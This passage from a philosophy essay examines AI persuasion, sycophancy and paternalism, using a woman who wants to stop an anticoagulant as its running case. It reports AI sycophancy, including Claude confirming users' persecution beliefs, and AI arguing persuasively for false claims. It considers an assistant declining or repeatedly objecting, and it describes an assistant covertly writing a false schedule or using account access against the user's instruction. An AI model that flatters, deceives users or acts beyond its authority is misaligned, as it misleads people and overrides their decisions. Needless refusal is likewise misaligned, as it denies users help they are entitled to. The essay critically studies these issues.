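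The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. People who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had "lied or made things up" (correlation 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

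It can be reasonable to be moved by the number of reasons. Ten claims are usually better evidence than two if each is likely to be true and they don't all rest on the same source. But that assumes the speaker would have struggled to find ten claims for the other side. An AI can find dozens for either side in seconds, so the number it offers doesn't show how good its case is. Giving weight to the number of reasons may have served people well with human speakers, but they may need to stop doing it with AI assistants.

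These experiments measure what people say they think, which is mainly evidence about receptivity. Testing reactivity requires measuring what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to a professional canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by about 21 pence. So reasons from an AI can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when little is at stake.

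### When the assistant agrees

In these experiments the researchers decided which side the AI would take, but an ordinary assistant often takes the user's side. Companies train their models partly on people's ratings of the answers, and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can encourage sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to put agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy.

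Suppose the woman with the anticoagulant is 70 per cent confident that she doesn't need the drug, and the assistant agrees with her. If it agrees with 90 per cent of the users who are right and 80 per cent of those who are wrong, her confidence should rise only to about 72 per cent. But if she assumes that it agrees with only 10 per cent of those who are wrong, her confidence will rise to about 95 per cent. Her response would be sensible given that assumption, but she would be treating agreement that mostly repeats her own view as a second opinion.

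The experiments in which an AI argued for conspiracy theories give some idea of how people respond to an AI that agrees with them. Participants already half believed the theories, and they found the AI more collaborative when it argued for the theories than when it argued against them. Their trust in AI also rose more, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37. However, the AI offered evidence as well as agreement, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

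Sharma and colleagues looked for related problems in 1.5 million real conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentic to her, or her actions don't fit her values. This definition covers both accuracy about the facts, which also concerns Knutzen, and authenticity. They mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what the user really values or does afterwards.

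About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8 per cent. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048 per cent of all conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018 per cent. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, saying things like "it wasn't me".

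When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it was usually by endorsing what the user already thought rather than by making something up. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or governments were persecuting them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Some of these users asked, "am I crazy?" That question invites reasons against their suspicions, but Claude rarely gave such reasons consistently. So the fact that these users kept their beliefs doesn't show that they were unable to reconsider them.

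Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They may have liked the agreement, or they may have wanted someone else to decide. Either way, a company that trains its assistant to win approval has an incentive to leave out the reasons its users most need to hear.

The rates may be too low, because people who act on bad advice and regret it often don't come back to say so. They may also be too high. Claude models rated the conversations, and in a test over 95 per cent of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. If the models wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, these errors would account for about 50 of the 76 severe cases in every 100,000 conversations. Anthropic also has an interest in how its product looks, and outsiders cannot check the ratings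 because the researchers withheld the transcripts to protect users' privacy. The findings are not very flattering to Claude, which is some reason to trust them, but they cover only one assistant.

Sharma and colleagues rated whether Claude challenged a questionable belief. They did not count how often it raised a sound objection and then dropped it when the user pushed back. They also did not compare users Claude agreed with to similar users it contradicted, so we can't tell from their figures how agreement affects people's willingness to reconsider.

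### Good and bad reasons in the same person

These experiments compare groups, so they don't show how any one person responds when the reasons differ. When Costello and colleagues had an AI argue for or against a theory, each person heard only one side before giving a new rating. An average change of about 12 points in each direction could mean that everyone changes their rating a little in response to any argument, or that half change it by 24 points whichever side they hear and the other half never change it. Either group could also include a few people who change their rating only for good reasons.

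Costello and colleagues estimated that people who trusted AI more changed their views more in both directions, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. An assistant that treated a user's changes of mind as evidence that she responds to reasons might therefore be measuring her trust in AI.

It is also unclear whether good reasons have more lasting effects than bad ones. In the studies where the quality of the reasons varied most, researchers could not let participants leave with false beliefs, so they corrected those beliefs immediately. Studies with follow-ups months later mostly compared an AI with human persuaders or with no argument.

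| Experiment | How the reasons differed | Change straight afterwards | Latest follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy dialogues, 2024 | Nearly all the claims were accurate | Belief fell by about 20% | Still present after two months |
| Removing ingredients, 2026 | Evidence or no evidence | Belief fell by 10.9 points with evidence and 3.8 without | None |
| Arguing for or against a theory, 2026 | Mostly false or mostly sound conclusions | Belief rose by 13.6 points or fell by 12.1 | None, because of the correction |
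| British political issues, 2025 | Accuracy varied between models and instructions | Opinion moved by 9.4 points on average | 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month |
| AI and expert humans, 2026 | Accuracy varied between models | Opinion moved by 12.9 points after talking to an AI | 1.9 points after five to ten months |

People often remember a conclusion and forget the reasons for it, so a lasting change in belief wouldn't prove that they had understood those reasons. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that talking to an AI lowered people's belief in misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at telling what is true. They may have learned that a particular story was false without getting better at judging other stories.

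A better experiment would give the same person strong and weak reasons on several occasions, without saying which were which, and check weeks later what she believed and why. It would also involve a choice that matters to her. These participants judged conspiracy theories and government policies, or decided what to do with a pound, and few had as much at stake as someone deciding whether to stop an anticoagulant. But researchers could hardly give real patients bad reasons for stopping their medicine. They could use an imaginary drug, though people might not think as hard if they knew the risk of a stroke wasn't real.

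## What may an assistant do when a choice does not respond to reasons?

Even the best questions leave an assistant unsure whether a user can respond to reasons. But suppose the assistant somehow knows that the woman who denies her risk of a stroke can't take it in. Anyone who concludes from this that the assistant should try to keep her on her tablets is treating three different claims as one.

- Her choice was poor, because she had more reason to continue.
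- She lacked the ability to choose well.
- Someone else may decide for her.

People who are able to choose well often don't. Randy, for example, can get off the couch but spends the day there anyway. We can't infer from a poor choice that someone lacks the ability to choose well, because nearly everyone who has it sometimes fails to use it.

A missing ability also doesn't put anyone else in charge. If a man can't manage money, his neighbour may not simply take over his bank account. We need a further premise about who may decide for him, on which matters and by what standard. After a judge found that Sudiksha Thirumalesh lacked capacity, a court still had to work out which treatment would be best for her, and nobody has given the assistant a role like that court's.

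Showing that someone can't respond to reasons isn't enough to justify interfering with her. Hard paternalists don't think it is always necessary either, since they would sometimes stop a person who can see her reasons perfectly well.

### Rule by those who know the good

Critics of normative competence accounts suspect that defenders of these accounts will make these inferences anyway. Knutzen reports that John Christman, who defends a formal account, has two main worries. One is that people's protection from paternalism would vary on a "sliding-scale" with their competence. The other is that the state would feel invited to bring people's choices into line with the true and the good. For example, a government that regarded religious belief as a failure to respond to evidence might claim that re-educating believers makes them more autonomous.

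Knutzen replies that what autonomy is and who may promote it are separate questions. Knutzen's definition doesn't recommend re-education, and formal accounts also leave the second question open. A government could accept Gerald Dworkin's definition, which requires critical reflection, and send everyone to weekly classes in self-examination without contradicting it. Knutzen adds that some liberals, including Mill and Raz, give the state some role in promoting good lives, so a theory that invited the state to do this wouldn't be illiberal for that reason alone.

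This answers the worry about promoting autonomy well, but the worry about protection less well. Since Knutzen makes the right to be left alone depend on a threshold, whoever sets the threshold decides who has the right. He suggests setting it low, and thinks we may owe people above it what Ian Carter calls "opacity respect", which means treating them as equals by refusing to look closely at how competent each of them is. He also thinks there may be good reasons to rely on simple procedural tests, even if they count too many people as competent, because assessors disagree about values, make mistakes and abuse their power. He admits that he can't fully show that his account is compatible with liberalism.

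These safeguards protect people above the threshold well but do little for people just below it. The same is true of any theory that ties protection to an ability. A theory that required critical reflection would give the retired teacher with Alzheimer's disease less protection than Knutzen's account does.

Opacity respect also counts against using a conversation to grade a user's autonomy. Knutzen writes mainly about the state, and we don't object when a friend forms a view of our judgement. But a company that advises millions of people under a single policy seems more like a state than a friend in this respect.

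Knutzen thinks that if most adults weren't normatively competent, we should in principle accept far more paternalism, because they would be like children in this respect. Many liberals would resist this implication. He allows that we may have a somewhat idealised view of our own competence. But he suggests that treating people as competent may help make them so, much as a teenager learns to manage money by having some. An assistant that made every hard decision for its users would deprive them of this practice.

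### Having the last word

Other reasons to defer to someone don't depend on how well she responds to reasons. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020) distinguishes two values that people call autonomy. A person has non-alienation in a matter to the extent that her own deep commitments determine what happens, and sovereignty if she has the last word.

Sovereignty and a life that fits one's deepest commitments usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. Suppose the woman with the anticoagulant dreads losing her speech more than anything, and stops taking her tablets in a moment of irritation. If her sister secretly crushed them into her food, her life would fit her deepest commitments better than before, but she would have lost the final say over what goes into her body. Enoch thinks paternalistic intervention is always, at least on the face of it, an attack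 on sovereignty, even when it makes a person's life fit better with what she cares about.

Sovereignty in this sense requires no particular skill at weighing reasons. Some people are still unfit to have the last word, such as a toddler deciding when to cross the road, so the value of sovereignty doesn't remove the need for a threshold. But it helps to explain why the threshold should be low. Feinberg's comparison with a sovereign state also supports a low threshold. A government that ignores its economists is still the government, and its neighbours may not seize its treasury just because they would manage it better. Knutzen would still base people's sovereignty on their ability to respond to reasons. But one could take the comparison more literally and say that a state with a working government is sovereign even if it deliberates badly.

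Enoch suggests another reason to defer. He thinks that consent matters because autonomy does, but that it may still matter somewhat when autonomy is missing. If a society treats asking for consent as the standard way to show respect for autonomy, overriding someone's refusal may have a meaning beyond its effect on her. A nurse who ignores a confused patient's "no" does something she ought to regret, even if the patient needed the injection.

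Mill argued that the state may not forcibly end Mormon polygamy, since the women involved agreed to it. Enoch criticises him for not asking what conditions had shaped their agreement. Enoch argues that if injustice caused a person's preferences, she is less autonomous, and this affects how strong the reasons against interfering are. But he draws only tentative political conclusions, partly because of the value of sovereignty. A defect in how someone came to choose can therefore weaken the autonomy-based reason for deferring to her while the sovereignty-based reason remains.

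### The cost of interfering with the wrong person

So far we have assumed the assistant knows that the woman can't respond to reasons. In practice it would have to guess, and if it wrongly concluded that she couldn't, it would be interfering with someone entitled to decide for herself.

On the invented figures for the test of autonomy, an assistant that overrode every user who kept to their choice after hearing a counter-reason would wrong 570 capable people to help 45 who lacked the ability. Even if such a sum could justify this, the good done to each person helped would have to be almost 13 times as great as the wrong done to each capable person. If the assistant overrode only those who would still refuse a much larger benefit, it would wrong 57 capable people to help 36, and the good would have to be about 1.6 times as great as the wrong.

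The assistant can also be wrong about the drug. In the earlier example, only 79 per cent of the women it told to take an anticoagulant needed one. If its errors about the drug are independent of its errors about people, overriding 100 users who kept to their choice would help only about 6 who both lacked the ability and needed the drug.

Preventing one stroke might well outweigh frustrating 13 choices, so the calculation alone doesn't rule out interference. A hard paternalist could even deny that the 570 were wronged. But anyone who thinks people have a right to make bad choices will doubt that we may weigh benefits against wrongs in this way, and an assistant's makers have no obvious authority to do so.

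### What ordinary people think consent requires

Philosophers usually say that consent is valid only if it is autonomous. This could mean that the person must *have* the ability to decide autonomously, or that she must *use* it. *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2022) reports three experiments on which of these views non-philosophers hold.

In the first experiment, 364 participants read about a man who says yes to ankle surgery, sex after a date or a police search of his home. Some read that he was able to weigh the pros and cons and did so, some that he was able to but said yes without a moment's thought, and some that he was completely incapable of weighing them. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that he had given consent. The average was 5.98 when he weighed the pros and cons, 6.38 when he was able to but didn't, and 4.78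 when he was incapable of it.

The second experiment described the bad decisions more concretely. A patient called Marvin agrees to surgery on impulse, under pressure from his friends, without informing himself, or because of a superstition, and the story states that surgery is the wrong choice for him. The 384 participants rated his consent 5.93 if he was capable of doing better and 5.21 if he wasn't. When Marvin thought carefully and chose rightly, they rated his consent 6.15. This is not significantly higher than 5.93, though Demaree-Cotton and Sommers describe the evidence for no difference as weak.

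Thoughtlessness did matter in the third experiment, in which Jessica is in hospital and lets Sam sell her diamond bracelet. Participants rated her consent 5.84 if she thought it over, 4.80 if she didn't bother to and 2.75 if strong medication prevented her. But they also rated the thoughtless Jessica as less *capable* of rational decisions than the careful one (4.96 compared with 5.88), although the story described the two in the same words. They may have inferred from her careless choice that she lacked an ability. This experiment is the least reliable of the three, since about half of the people recruited failed the attention checks or wrote gibberish, leaving only 153.

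On the whole, people seem to care more about whether someone has the ability than about whether she uses it, which fits Knutzen's view of protection. But the results don't support Knutzen over formal theorists, because the incapable characters could neither weigh pros and cons nor be guided by their own values, and either defect could explain the low ratings. The characters also all agreed to something, while the woman with the anticoagulant is refusing treatment, and people might demand less of a refusal than of an agreement.

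The participants also judged whether Sam acted wrongly. He cared only about the money and suspected that Jessica would regret the sale. When she hadn't thought about it, they tended to agree that she had consented but rated his conduct only 2.43 out of 7 for moral permissibility. They evidently thought that it can be wrong to take advantage of a person's valid consent. So an assistant that doesn't want to help with a foolish choice can say so without claiming that the person making it lacks autonomy.

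### What the assistant could do

The assistant has several options, which differ in how far they replace the woman's judgement with its own.

1. It can inform her of the risk.
2. It can ask her a question, such as whether she would still stop if her cardiologist were right.
3. It can object once, saying that it thinks she is making a mistake.
4. It can help and add a warning.
5. It can repeat its objection after she has understood it.
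6. It can decline to help.
7. It can act against her instruction, for example by writing a false schedule that keeps her on the drug.

Warning the woman and then helping her is better than repeating the objection, because she gets what she asked for without having to win an argument. Repeating the objection leaves the decision with her but pressures her by wearing down her patience.

It is harder to say whether declining to help interferes with someone's liberty. A friend who won't drive a gambler to the casino doesn't usually interfere with his liberty, because he can take a bus. The same is true of an assistant that declines when its user can get help elsewhere, but if every assistant followed the same policy, declining would be closer to interference because it would remove the alternatives. In this case declining would also achieve very little, since the woman can stop taking her tablets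 without help. She would only lose advice, such as to tell her cardiologist first, ask about other medicines and learn the early signs of a stroke.

Acting against her instruction is different in kind. A false schedule would deceive her about what she was swallowing and take the final decision from her without her knowledge. The assistant would have no authority to do this even if she couldn't respond to reasons. It would also have no authority to use any access to her accounts to renew a prescription she told it to cancel.

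| Option | She denies the risk | She accepts the risk but hates the treatment | She gives no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Yes, with figures for people like her | Only about what she may not know, such as other medicines | Yes, briefly |
| Ask | Whether she would stop if the risk were real | Whether fewer bruises would change her mind | Whether she wants to discuss it |
| Object once | Yes | If she asks for its opinion | Only to the risk, since it doesn't know her reasons |
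| Help with a warning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat | Only with new information | No | No |
| Decline | Only with signs of confusion or illness besides the denial | Only with such signs | Only with such signs |
| Act against the instruction | No | No | No |

Asking a question or giving a short warning before providing the schedule is like stopping the man at the bridge just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. It takes a few seconds, and a soft paternalist could ask for nothing more here. The woman who denies the risk has already had a warning, so the assistant has some reason to check that she understood it. After that, it can learn little more.

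The assistant gives the three women the same help, but the philosophical differences between them explain why it should talk to each about different things. A lecture on strokes would insult someone who can recite the figures, and discussing only bruises would not help someone who thinks she runs no risk.

Some signs would justify more caution, such as the woman not knowing what year it is, believing that her neighbour has poisoned the tablets, or hoping that a stroke will kill her. These are reasons for concern apart from her disagreement with the assistant. The assistant should then focus on getting her to someone who can assess her and look after her, and it may decline to write the schedule in the meantime, but both steps fall far short of deciding for her.

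### When other people are at risk

Suppose instead that the woman drives a school bus and could have a stroke at the wheel. Her sovereignty covers only her own life, so she can't consent to the danger on the children's behalf. The assistant could decline to help her hide her decision from her employer even if it didn't doubt her autonomy, because responding well to reasons doesn't give a driver any more right to endanger her passengers.

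How well she responds to reasons still matters in practice, because a driver who can see the danger to the children may agree to stop driving. If she won't, contacting her employer without her permission would be a much more serious step than declining. The assistant might have misunderstood her job, the drug, or whether she means what she says. Contacting her employer could be justified only if the harm were grave and likely, nobody could prevent it in a gentler way, and the assistant had some legitimate authority to report people.

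If she asked how to stop her *mother's* tablets, her own ability to respond to reasons would hardly matter. The assistant would need to know what her mother wants and, if her mother can't decide, who is entitled to decide for her.

The woman's sister would have to look after her if she had a stroke, so the sister has good reason to object. But the final decision about the woman's treatment is still her own. Nearly everything people do puts some burden on their families, and if that were enough to take a choice out of the protected area, very little would remain in it.

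### Rules and judgement

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave. It mostly describes factors and priorities for Claude to weigh in reaching a "holistic" judgement, rather than fixed rules such as to object once and then help. It keeps absolute prohibitions for a few things Claude should never do.

An assistant that uses judgement can handle the school bus and the poisoned tablets better than one that follows a rule written without such cases in mind. But judgement also gives the assistant more room to treat a user's disagreement as a sign that she isn't responding to reasons. She may not know what she has to say to get help, whereas under a fixed rule she knows that she will hear one objection. A sensible compromise would be to fix the limits, such as never deceiving a user for her own good, and leave the conversation to judgement.

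It also matters who sets the assistant's priorities. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, says the constitution makes Claude's decisions more transparent and openly gives Anthropic's interests general precedence over those of users. This may be reasonable for many purposes, since the company is responsible for its product. But it makes the assistant poorly suited to decide on a user's behalf, because we expect anyone who does that to put the user's interests first.

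### How assistants have behaved in tests

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, tested how far 20 models supported their users' agency, which they define as the capacity to willfully shape one's future through action. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write and select 500 user messages for each of six behaviours, and OpenAI's o3 to score each reply out of ten, deducting points for faults. Three of the six behaviours are closely related to the woman's case.

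| What a good reply does | Average of all models | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a false statement in the user's message | 30.7% | 34.8% | 25.9% | 34.3% |
| Accepts the user's unusual values | 41.6% | 23.3% | 56.2% | 50.2% |
| Leaves an important decision to the user | 38.7% | 60.7% | 30.3% | 21.4% |

The test of whether models correct false statements resembles the case of the woman who denies her risk. The models usually neither corrected the mistake nor repeated it. They also seldom asked clarifying questions when information was missing, scoring only 12.8 per cent on average for this. So they often failed to take the steps that displace a user's judgement least.

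In the test of values, users cared about something odd, such as palindromic numbers, and were willing to give up money or another ordinary benefit for it. Models lost points for steering them back towards that benefit. Anthropic's models did worst on this test, although they had the best results overall. When Sturgeon and colleagues read the replies, they found that models generally accepted strange values, so the percentages may overstate how common the steering was. Models might steer someone who hates bruises less than someone who loves palindromes, because hating bruises is a much more familiar reason.

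The test of important decisions is harder to interpret. Users asked the model to make a decision for them, such as whether to quit a job, argued that it should, and said they would act on its answer. Models typically expressed hesitation and then recommended something. OpenAI's models averaged 21.2 per cent, ranging from 2.1 for GPT-4.1 Mini to 48.8 for o3. Sturgeon and colleagues deduct points for deciding because they think people shouldn't settle such matters based on one reply. Although that may be good advice, a user who asks for a recommendation has also made a choice, and an assistant that withholds the recommendation for her own good overrides that choice. In terms of Enoch's distinction, the benchmark sometimes gives credit for limiting a user's sovereignty to protect her agency.

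To check o3's marking, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, o3 agreed with the average human score at 0.58, while individual people agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. o3's marking is therefore reasonably consistent with human opinion, though people disagree quite a lot about what supports agency.

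Each test consisted of a single message, so the results can't show what a model does after a user has heard its objection and rejected it. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. Newer models in the benchmark from OpenAI, Google and Meta tended to be more accepting of unusual values than older ones, but Anthropic's were not, so we can't extend a trend to estimate how current assistants would score.

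Ghanbari Haez (2026), in *Socio-Normative Trustworthiness of LLM Agents*, describes experiments that come closer to conflicts between a user and an authority. In these scenarios, a user has to choose between their own judgement and an expert's, or between their interests and their obligations, or has to make a choice that depends on their values. The user says what they want from the assistant, such as help with thinking but not a decision, and the advice can favour conformity, self-assertion or compromise. Ghanbari Haez reports that models strongly preferred compromise. They pushed users in less powerful roles towards negotiated deference and gave more support to users in powerful roles who wanted to assert themselves. The paper is a short summary of doctoral research and gives no scores, sample sizes or model names, so we can't tell how large these differences were.

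If current assistants share this tendency, the woman may get different advice as a patient than as a hospital manager. As a patient who wanted to stop, she would be advised to ask her cardiologist about a lower dose. This might be an excellent suggestion, but the assistant would have no reason to make it more insistently to her as a patient than as a manager, because her blood clots the same way in either role.
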